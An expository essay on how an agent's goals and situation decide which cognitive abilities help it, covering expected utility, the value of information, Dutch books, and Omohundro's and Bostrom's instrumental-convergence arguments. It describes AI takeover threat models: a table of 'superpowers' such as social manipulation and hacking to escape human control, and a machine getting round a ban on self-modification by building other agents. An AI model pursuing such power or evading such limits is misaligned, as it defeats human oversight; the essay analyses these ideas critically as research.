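# Which cognitive abilities help an agent, given its goals and situation

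## What makes a cognitive ability useful to an agent

A cognitive ability is a capacity to perceive, remember, predict, learn, reason or plan. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on advanced artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) argues that gains in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions and so make the agent more likely to get what it wants. But he adds that which cognitive abilities are useful as a means to an agent's ends "depends both on the agent's final goals and its situation".

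The two claims are compatible because an ability can help most agents while helping some far more than others and doing a few more harm than good. To work out how much its usefulness depends on the agent, we need some terms from decision theory and a way to quantify usefulness.

### Agents, goals and situations

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An agent's policy specifies what it does in each circumstance it may meet. The chapter's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its policy is to suck up dirt if its current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

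A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and anything that helps the agent achieve it has instrumental value. Ethics has a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example that helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, which is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. This chain of reasons eventually reaches something that "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain is good because of it. An agent's reasons for wanting things form a similar chain, but it can end in any goal, whether or not the goal is good. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A good memory for numbers has instrumental value to this agent, but kindness probably has none.

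An agent's situation is everything besides its goals that affects which abilities help it: its environment, resources, rivals, advisers and time. *Intelligent Agents* describes an automated taxi that might operate in Southern California, where snow is rare, or in Alaska, where it is common. The passengers want the same thing in both places, but the taxi needs different abilities to provide it.

The vacuum cleaner shows that an agent's goals and its situation each affect which abilities are useful. Suppose it earns a point for every clean square at every time step, is given the layout of its world, and clean squares stay clean. Then no policy has a better expected score than the one-line rule of cleaning the current square if it is dirty and otherwise moving to the other one. If the machine also loses a point for each move, this rule does badly because the machine keeps moving between two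 clean squares. A better machine would stop once it had determined that both were clean, which requires memory, an ability that added nothing under the first scoring rule, because it can't see both squares at once. Under the original scoring, the machine would have to explore if it weren't given the layout of the floor.

Most agents cannot be certain what their actions will bring about, so decision theorists compare actions by expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

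EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The entry then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. A goal therefore has to include how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, because the order alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

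The expected utility of a choice also depends on what the agent could know when it chose. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty street in Paris and is killed by a cargo door that falls off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational. By the same standard, one lucky success does not make an ability useful.

### What "smarter" runs together

Calling one agent smarter than another can mean that it has more information, reasons better with the information it has, or has a particular skill. For example, suppose a courier chooses each morning between a hill road and a coast road, one of which a storm may close. A notice at the fork naming the closed road gives the courier information. A courier with no notice who sees a falling barometer and clouds over the hills, and works out which road will close, is reasoning better from evidence that was already available. A courier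 who has learned to drive through floodwater may deliver the parcel without finding out anything about the weather.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes two ways an agent can acquire information. The agent can gather new evidence, or it can improve its own cognition and extract more from the evidence it already has. The paper's formal argument treats the two alike, which is reasonable because both leave the agent better informed. In practice, they require different amounts of resources, and their benefits last for different lengths of time. For a courier, a notice is useful for one morning, while better reasoning may also help with tomorrow's weather and possibly with the accounts.

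Researchers disagree more about where skill ends and intelligence begins. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized about seventy definitions of intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) finds two ideas in that phrase, skill at tasks and the capacity to acquire skills for new ones. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates the two more sharply, defining a skill as what achieves a specific goal under known conditions and intelligence as what creates new skills when the conditions are unfamiliar. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) instead argues that intelligence is itself particular to tasks, because different contexts force different trade-offs on an agent. Bostrom uses the word broadly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends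 reasoning in general, and he mentions knowledge separately.

Much of this disagreement is about what a word should mean. Whichever definition is used, evidence that one kind of smartness helps an agent is not evidence that the others do. For example, a courier who can always read the notice gains nothing from knowing how to use a barometer.

Bostrom and Roache (2011), in *Smart policy*, use "cognitive enhancement" for the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities, including perception, attention, memory and reasoning. Here the term also covers gains in knowledge, because Bostrom's claim about what helps an agent extends to many kinds of information.

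An ability to predict also differs from any one prediction. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe Anna, who has to decide on Sunday where her organisation's resources should be when a hurricane arrives on Friday. She knows that better forecasts will follow during the week. The value to her of being able to predict hurricanes depends on how accurate the forecasts are on each day before Friday, and on how much it costs to change plans already in motion. A precise forecast on Thursday night is not much use if the trucks need two days to turn round.

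### The net value of an ability

To an agent that will go on choosing well, Tarsney reasons, a position is worth the expected utility of the best strategy available from it. An ability changes the agent's position by changing which policies are available. Without some way of telling where the storm will strike, the courier cannot follow the policy "take whichever road will stay open", however much the courier would like to. Subtract what the ability costs, and the result is a measure of its worth:

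**Net value of an ability = expected utility of the best policy it makes available − its cost**

An enhancement is useful to an agent if it raises this figure, which means the best available policy must improve by more than the agent gives up to get the enhancement. Economists and computer scientists use a closely related formula for single pieces of information. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the information minus that of deciding without it, leaving out whatever the agent gives up to get it.

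The cost must be measured in the same units as the utility. Bostrom lists the time and effort spent acquiring an ability, and the storage and processing it needs afterwards. As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, a cost is something an agent does not want, so an assumption about what an ability costs is partly an assumption about the agent's desires. Learning meteorology has a lower cost for a courier who loves watching the sky than for one who would rather be asleep. The agent's goals therefore affect both the utilities and the cost in the formula. Its situation affects the formula through the probabilities and through what the agent could already do without the ability.

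The formula can overestimate how well an agent will do, because it assumes the agent finds and follows the best policy available. Finding that policy may take more computation than the agent can perform. The theory of bounded optimality starts from this limit and looks for the best program a given machine can run.

### A courier and the weather

Suppose the courier's only final goal is to deliver one parcel by noon. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so expected utility equals the probability of success. The courier is considering whether to learn weather forecasting. The time spent learning would lower expected utility by 0.02, the equivalent of losing one parcel in fifty.

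In calm country, the courier already succeeds with probability 0.95, and most failures come from punctures and wrong addresses, which forecasting can't prevent. Learning to forecast raises the probability of success to 0.96, but subtracting the 0.02 penalty for the ability leaves 0.94, so the courier ends up slightly worse off.

In storm country, a storm closes one of the two roads every morning. The hill road stays open on 60 mornings out of 100, so a courier who can't forecast does best by taking it every day, and succeeds with probability 0.60. A courier whose forecasts name the right road on 85 mornings out of 100 succeeds with probability 0.85. Subtracting the 0.02 penalty for forecasting leaves 0.83, which is still a large gain. The goal and the penalty are the same as before, and only the country is different.

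If the storms remain but the goal is now to deliver the parcel at any time within the week, a courier who meets a closed road can turn back and try again the next day. The courier succeeds with probability 0.99 with or without a forecast, so the whole 0.02 used for forecasting is wasted.

| Country | Goal | Without forecasting | With forecasting | After the cost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
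| Calm | Delivery by noon | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Stormy | Delivery by noon | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 | +0.23 |
| Stormy | Delivery within a week | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

If learning to forecast subtracted only 0.005, say, the courier in calm country would gain from it, ending with 0.955 rather than 0.95. The courier with a week to spare would not gain however small the deduction, because forecasting does nothing for that goal. Anyone who expects very capable agents to enhance their cognition easily can therefore answer the calm-country case, but not yet the other.

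*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value, meaning how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. An accurate forecast can have little value. For example, someone in a region with few storms who predicted "no storm" every morning would be right nearly every time but would not help anyone avoid storm damage.

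Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, measured how useful forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts are to people deciding whether to take precautions. They imagine a user who will lose an amount L if bad weather strikes and who can prevent the loss by paying C for precautions. The user should take precautions whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, for example, a probability above 0.1 is enough. A forecast scores 0 if it does no better than knowing how often such weather occurs, and 1 if it does as well as a perfect forecast. They scored forecasts, made four and six days ahead, of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. The centre's single high-resolution forecast had no value for users whose C/L was high or low. Its ensemble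 forecast, which uses a set of model runs to produce a probability, was worth more than the single forecast at every C/L.

Users at the extremes got nothing from the single forecast. Someone who can protect a crop for almost nothing will protect it every day, and someone for whom protection costs nearly as much as the loss will never protect it. A yes-or-no forecast would have to be very reliable before either of them should do otherwise. A probability lets each user act on their own threshold. The same forecast was useful to some people and worthless to others even on Palmer and Richardson's scale, which covers only the benefit side of net value because it leaves out what a forecast costs to produce or obtain.

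### Three views

Examples like these are compatible with three views of cognitive ability. The first is that almost any agent gains by becoming smarter. This would make cognitive enhancement a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means serve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many agents will probably pursue them. The second is that the useful abilities differ so much from case to case that little is true of agents in general. Bostrom's paper offers support for both views, which differ mainly on how often the benefits outweigh the drawbacks across different goals and situations. The third view, held by Gallow and by Thorstad in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that even if enhancement would help nearly every agent, this doesn't tell us much about what agents will pursue, because seeking an ability has its own drawbacks and risks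 and may conflict with other things the agent cares about.

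## The view that almost any agent gains by becoming smarter

The best-known argument for this view began as a prediction about machines. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better. Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build one, argued that machines of very different designs would all move towards more rational choice, for almost any starting goal, even though each new version would replace the one its makers understood.

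### Omohundro's argument for self-improvement

Omohundro begins with an agent that has a goal, works out the likely consequences of each available action, takes the action with the highest expected utility, and then revises its beliefs based on what happened. Suppose the agent can also change its own software or hardware. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) points out that such a change affects the agent's whole future, because a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves everything it does from then on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the agent spends resources on discovering and installing an improvement only once but benefits for as long as it runs, so it does best to improve itself early.

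The courier in calm country shows how much difference this makes. For a single parcel, the courier lost 0.02 by learning to forecast and gained only 0.01 from the forecast. If the courier instead delivers a parcel every working day and wants as many as possible to arrive by noon, the gains make up for that loss in two days, and over 250 deliveries they add about two and a half parcels. A long future only multiplies the benefit an ability has each time it is used, so the courier with a week for each delivery still gains nothing, because forecasting doesn't help with any single delivery.

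Omohundro also argues that irrational agents waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving round the bay, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about a roulette wheel may accept a set of bets that loses money wherever the ball lands. An agent without such flaws, which Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, according to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s.

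Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that cause trouble in practice. Omohundro recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and came back to fight it every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered car bumpers, so evolution had not removed this vulnerability. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for flaws before they cause trouble, and it would have a reason to fix them if the repair did not take too many resources. But a flaw that is very unlikely to harm the machine may not be worth the effort of finding.

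An agent that changes itself also risks accidentally altering its goals, which would lead it to act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they change anything. This is one of the few parts of the argument that concern a particular cognitive ability, modeling oneself accurately, rather than intelligence in general.

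*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A companion paper, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Most cognitive gains come under efficiency, which covers better algorithms, better data compression and a principle for dividing resources among an agent's parts. New concepts come under creativity. An agent whose goals conflict with a drive need not follow it, but it loses some benefit by holding back.

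Omohundro thinks that forbidding a capable machine to improve itself would probably fail. A machine designed to be averse to altering its own code might build other agents to do the improved computing, or add a layer of software that it could alter freely while leaving the original code alone. Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that wants only to win games of chess against good players. It would improve its search algorithms and want money for chess books and tutors.

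Omohundro supports these claims by reasoning about ideal agents rather than observing real ones. The only figure about people in the *AGI-08 Talk* is the $8 billion size of the human self-improvement industry, which is evidence that people want to improve themselves but not that they succeed. The argument is strongest for an agent that has a long future, can change itself easily, and can foresee which changes will help.

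### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom puts the idea more generally. He starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goal from its high intelligence, so we need another way to predict what it will do. Bostrom suggests looking for means that would help with nearly any goal.

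The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow disputes this inference. Bostrom discusses five candidate means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent has to resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. In the same way, an agent could work hard at becoming smarter without any curiosity or love of learning.

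Of the five means that help with many goals, cognitive enhancement is special because it also helps an agent notice the others. Bostrom observes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it. For example, an agent that is too dull to see the use of money won't try to earn any, even if money would be very useful to it.

Bostrom's direct argument for enhancement is that it tends to improve decisions. He adds that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information. Some mathematics supports this second claim, because in the standard models the value of information is never negative.

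### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The usual proof comes from a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor could calculate the horse's chance of winning from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything known about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second.

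Good answered that the bettor can expect to make better decisions with it. Others had already reached similar results. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version for repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 60 to a walker in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

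| Policy | Rain (probability 0.3) | Dry (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always leave it | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 60 | 100 | 88 |

Without a forecast, the walker does best to leave the umbrella at home, for an expected payoff of 70. With a perfect forecast, the walker carries it only on wet days and expects 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, so the forecast is worth 88 − 70 = 18.

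To prove that free information can never lower expected utility, divide the expected utility of each act among the results that an observation might give. Let g(a, e) be the share of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e:

g(a, e) = Σ P(s and e) × U(a, s), summed over the possible states of the world s

Adding up g(a, e) over all the results gives the whole expected utility of a. An agent that decides without looking must choose one act for every result, so the best it can expect is

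max over a of [ Σ g(a, e), summed over e ]

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, and can expect

Σ [ max over a of g(a, e) ], summed over e

If b is the best act without looking, then for every result e, the largest g(a, e) is at least g(b, e), because b is still available. Summing over the results shows that the expected value of choosing after looking is at least that of choosing without looking. More generally, the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. For the walker, carrying the umbrella gets 18 of its 60 from rainy days and 42 from dry ones, while leaving it gets 0 and 70. Taking the larger number in each kind of weather gives 18 + 70 = 88.

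Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total net income can set one tax regime for all fifty US states or choose the best regime for each state separately. The second approach can't do worse, because the government could always choose the same regime everywhere.

The proof also shows that information is worth nothing if and only if a single act is best whatever the result. Suppose the walker has a good raincoat, so that leaving the umbrella is worth 65 on a wet day. Leaving it is now better in any weather, so even a perfect forecast has no value.

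Imperfect forecasts can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose a forecast is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the day is wet or dry. When it predicts rain, the chance of a dry day falls from 0.7 to about 0.61. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 61, still more than the 60 from taking it, so the forecast changes the walker's confidence but not the decision. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, a prediction of rain lowers the chance of a dry day to about 0.37, and the walker takes the umbrella. Expected utility rises to 0.38 × 60 + 0.56 × 100 = 78.8.

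Even this better forecast will mislead the walker on 14 days in 100, when it predicts rain and the day is dry. The walker then carries an umbrella for nothing and would have done better to ignore the forecast. Good's theorem concerns what the agent can expect before it looks, so true or well-founded information can still leave the agent worse off in a particular case.

The proof depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that it requires no money or time and closes off no opportunities. Making the observation must not change the relevant facts or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly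 and then choose the best act. Someone who would respond to any forecast by choosing the worst act has no reason to listen to one. Bostrom adds that the standard model leaves out any value the agent places on knowledge for its own sake, and assumes that other agents can't see into its mind. Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem where such assumptions fail, but a free weather forecast comes close to meeting them all.

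The theorem does not restrict the agent's goal. The proof is the same whether U represents a preference for dry clothes, chess victories or grains of sand counted. This is the best support for the claim that almost any agent gains from knowing more, though the gain may be zero. The theorem shows that the benefit of free information is never negative, but its size depends on the agent's goals and situation.

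An agent can also become smarter without receiving new information. Skyrms shows that the theorem applies much more widely than Good's proof suggests, provided the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. For example, supposing that it will end up giving rain a probability of 0.8, it should now give rain a probability of 0.8. The change could come from an impression too vague to put into words, or from a period of thought that leads to an insight without any new observation. Reasoning that uses no resources and that the agent has grounds to trust therefore can't lower its expected utility either. Good made a similar point about memory. Looking through one's own records is a kind of observation, so an agent should keep consulting them as long as doing so uses practically no resources.

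### Using one ability to acquire others

An agent might benefit from greater intelligence and still lack the particular skills its goal requires. Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) addresses this by arguing that some abilities can be converted into others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six skill sets that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world.

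| Skill set | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, influencing what others do, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
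| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on its plans |

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and an AI has one only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world.

Intelligence amplification differs from the other five because an AI that is good enough at it can develop the rest. An AI that was excellent at AI research but very bad at dealing with people could design the social skills it lacked, so it would not need to start with the abilities that suited its goal. If Bostrom is right, the ability to acquire new abilities is useful for nearly any goal, even if the other useful abilities differ greatly from one goal to another.

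However, conversion takes time and resources. An agent that has to persuade someone this afternoon doesn't have time to redesign itself first, and an agent with only moderate skill at AI research may never manage the conversion. Intelligence amplification is also not the only ability that can lead to others. A reader commenting on the guide imagines an AI that can only trade shares. If it made enough money, it could pay others to do what it can't do itself.

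Bostrom also chose the six skills for their use in gaining control of the world rather than for their general usefulness. An agent whose goal requires no such control might have little use for hacking or social manipulation, even if it could acquire those skills easily.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to humans, whose slightly larger set of mental abilities made them dominant over other animals. Davis replies that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligent machine and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison.

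Another comment on the guide suggests that humans may have succeeded because of specific improvements in storing and communicating information, which let each generation build on the last, and not because of general intelligence. If so, the human example is evidence that a few particular abilities are valuable, but not that any increase in intelligence brings power.

### A formal model of convergent goals

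In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to express Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning mathematically. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each from those that the assigned resources allow. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it follows the feasible strategy with the highest utility.

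In this model extra resources can never hurt, because they only add to the actions the agent can take. Good's argument is similar, since an agent that looks first can still do what it would have done without looking.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a way of acting in a region that may borrow resources but returns all of them and produces something extra. Their example is solar panels, which generate more energy than it takes to build them. Suppose an agent doesn't care about the state of a region, but a cheap lunch is available there, and its proceeds would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's own state could make to the agent's goals.

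A toy example called the Bit Universe illustrates the result. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent cares only about the first, where all three bits are 0. It starts with no energy. If it uses only the first region, it can burn one bit to set another to 1, but it can never have more than one bit set to 1. If it burns the three bits in the second region, it can set all three bits in the first to 1.

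Benson-Tilsen and Soares regard their results as a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis, which seems fair for resources. Technology can also count as a resource in their model, because a new technique makes new actions possible. The model is much less informative about cognition, because its agent already finds the best strategy among all those available to it, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares liken to being more or less omniscient. Such an agent has nothing to learn and no use for better reasoning, so the model can't show the value of either.

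The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so its actions there cannot improve its own mind. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest roughly representing faster computing by letting an agent that normally acts once every hundred turns acquire resources that allow it to act more often. They call such workarounds "somewhat ad hoc". They leave agents with limited reasoning to future work, which they expect might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning logical truths that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational. Their theorems therefore support the part of the convergence thesis that concerns resources, and extend to cognitive enhancement only by analogy.

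### The first superintelligence

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for one special case. He argues that a rational agent would value enhancement very highly if its final goals were fairly unbounded, so that it could always use more resources, and if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming smarter might then give the agent a decisive advantage over everyone else, and with it the power to shape the future of life from Earth and the use of all resources within reach.

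On this view, almost any agent gains by becoming smarter because so much is at stake. *Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's estimate that the matter and energy available through space colonization could support at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives. Suppose that an enhancement lowers an agent's utility by c but raises its probability of obtaining these resources by p, and that obtaining them would add V to its utility. The enhancement is worth having if p × V is greater than c, which can be true even for a tiny p when V is this large.

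p × V is large only if both of Bostrom's conditions hold. If the agent's utility levels off after a modest success, V is small however many galaxies are available. If rivals are far ahead, p is close to zero, and Bostrom notes that others may already have secured the resources a late starter could have used. Several agents might have reason to try for first place, but only one can take it, so the size of that prize can't establish that enhancement is worth much to agents in general.

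## The view that useful abilities differ with goals and circumstances

Bostrom argues that many kinds of agents will want to become smarter, but he allows for exceptions. Some kinds of rationality, intelligence and knowledge may not help an agent, and an agent that doesn't value understanding for its own sake has no reason to seek those. Learning may take more resources than it is worth. The agent may be able to rely on an expert instead of finding something out itself, and some flaws in its reasoning may never do any harm. An agent may also have reasons to stay ignorant, for instance if others would treat it differently once it knew something. Bostrom thinks all these considerations often matter for humans.

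Some of these exceptions come from the agent's goals and others from its situation. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, proposes distinguishing convergence over values, which is how many agents with different values would want a thing, from convergence over situations, which is how wide a range of situations it is useful in. In Grace's example, a warehouse full of corn would help with almost any goal, but only if its owner eats corn and fears an apocalypse, or can trade the corn. Computing hardware is useful in many more situations, but an agent that especially values the natural environment would not want to turn the world's resources into it.

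Instrumental convergence requires an ability to be useful across a wide range of both goals and situations, so an ability can fall short on either count. Forecasting fell short on both for the courier, who had little use for it in calm country and none when the goal allowed a whole week for delivery. The usual argument for having consistent beliefs about probabilities suggests that the usefulness of consistency, like that of corn, also depends on an agent's goals or circumstances, although consistency seems at first to help every agent everywhere and Omohundro treats its absence as a vulnerability.

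### How a Dutch book works

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one, but that together lose it money whatever happens. In storm country, a storm closes exactly one of the courier's two roads each morning, so the courier's probabilities for the two closures should add up to 1. If the courier gives 0.6 to the hill road closing and 0.6 to the coast road closing, they add up to 1.2.

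To this courier, a ticket that pays $1 if the hill road closes is worth 0.6 × $1, or 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if the coast road closes. A bookmaker sells the courier both tickets.

| | Hill road closes | Coast road closes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Payment on the hill ticket | $1.00 | $0 |
| Payment on the coast ticket | $0 | $1.00 |
| Courier's result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

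The bookmaker makes 20 cents without knowing anything about the weather. If the courier had given each road a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them, paying 80 cents for the pair and collecting $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for each way of breaking the basic rules of probability. Philosophers call beliefs coherent if they obey these rules and incoherent if they don't. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse: if an agent's betting prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee it a loss. For example, a courier who gives the roads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 may lose a bet, but no bookmaker can guarantee that loss in advance.

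### Agents that never bet

The incoherent courier loses only if somebody knows the courier's probabilities and offers the right tickets, and the courier buys them all. Bostrom concludes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that has a general policy against betting, has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs. It also saves the effort of finding and repairing them. The repair could be endless, because full coherence requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has yet proved.

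Even an agent that likes to bet may avoid a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has $4 and needs $2 of it for the bus home. This person might accept either of two $2 bets but would refuse to take both and risk having to walk. The Dutch book works only if the person takes both bets.

The bookmaker could also offer the reverse deal and buy the two tickets from the courier at 60 cents each. The courier would then collect $1.20, pay out $1, and make a certain profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the parallel argument, that agents ought to be incoherent, the "Czech Book Argument". But the deal gives incoherent agents no real advantage, because a coherent courier with probabilities of 0.4 for the hill ticket and 0.6 for the coast ticket would also accept it. Sixty cents is more than the hill ticket is worth to that courier and exactly what the coast ticket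 is worth.

Coherence matters much more to agents that, like betting shops, must quote prices and let other people choose which side to take. If such an agent's prices are incoherent, it is sure to lose money to an opponent who bets to win and makes no mistakes, whatever it wants the money for. Protection against Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, is therefore useful for a wide range of goals but in a much narrower range of situations.

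### What incoherence costs without a bookmaker

Every agent has to make decisions, and a decision resembles a bet. A courier who takes a hill road bets a morning's work that the road will stay open. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* suggests treating each decision as a forced choice among wagers for utility offered by an imaginary bookmaker. On this view, no agent can refuse to bet, and an incoherent agent will lose more often the further its beliefs depart from the laws of probability.

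The analogy leaves out that real bookmakers choose bets that exploit an agent's beliefs, whereas storms close roads regardless of what a courier believes. For an agent that faces no bookmaker, what matters is its average loss over the decisions it is likely to face. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) shows how to calculate this loss using a theorem that M. J. Schervish published in 1989.

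Many decisions between two acts depend on whether a probability is above some threshold. The walker with the umbrella, for example, should carry it if the probability of rain is above 0.4. A walker who believes the probability is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will still be right to carry it. A mistaken probability does harm only when it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. An agent that doesn't know which decisions are coming can average the loss from a mistake over all the thresholds it might meet, giving more weight to decisions that are more probable or have higher stakes.

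Suppose that every morning a machine offers the courier one ticket for each road, which pays $2 if that road closes. The machine sets each price at random, with every price between $0 and $2 equally likely, regardless of what the courier believes. The courier buys a ticket whenever it seems worth more than its price, and the loss is how much worse the courier does than someone who knew which road would close. The average loss on a ticket, in dollars, is then the square of the gap between the courier's probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the road closes and 0 if it doesn't. As before, the hill road closes on 40 mornings in 100 and the coast road on the other 60.

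| Probability for hill road closing | Probability for coast road closing | Coherent? | Average loss per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes | 48.0 cents |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | Yes | 48.1 cents |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | No | 48.3 cents |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 66.0 cents |

A bookmaker could take a certain 5 cents from the incoherent courier by charging 40 and 65 cents for two tickets, one on each road, that pay $1 if that road closes. Against the machine, the same courier would gain only about an eighth of a cent, whichever road closes, by moving to the nearest coherent beliefs, 0.375 and 0.625. The courier in the last row is coherent but has the odds for the two roads nearly reversed, and loses almost 18 cents more than the incoherent one. The incoherent courier takes the hill road and succeeds on 60 mornings in 100, while the coherent but mistaken one takes the coast road and succeeds on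 40.

Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set does better on average whatever turns out to be true. So incoherence is a disadvantage even without a bookmaker. But Konek also shows that the size of the loss a bookmaker could guarantee is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action. Suppose a coin has a known chance of 0.2 of landing heads. Someone who gives heads 0.2 and tails 0.794 is open to a Dutch book, unlike someone who gives each 0.5. Yet in any choice between two acts that depends on the coin, the first person's probabilities can be expected to do at least as well as the second's, and sometimes better.

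This affects how to interpret some tests of AI systems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores a forecaster by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers to related questions. The score detects contradictions, but forecasts with a low score could still be a poor basis for decisions.

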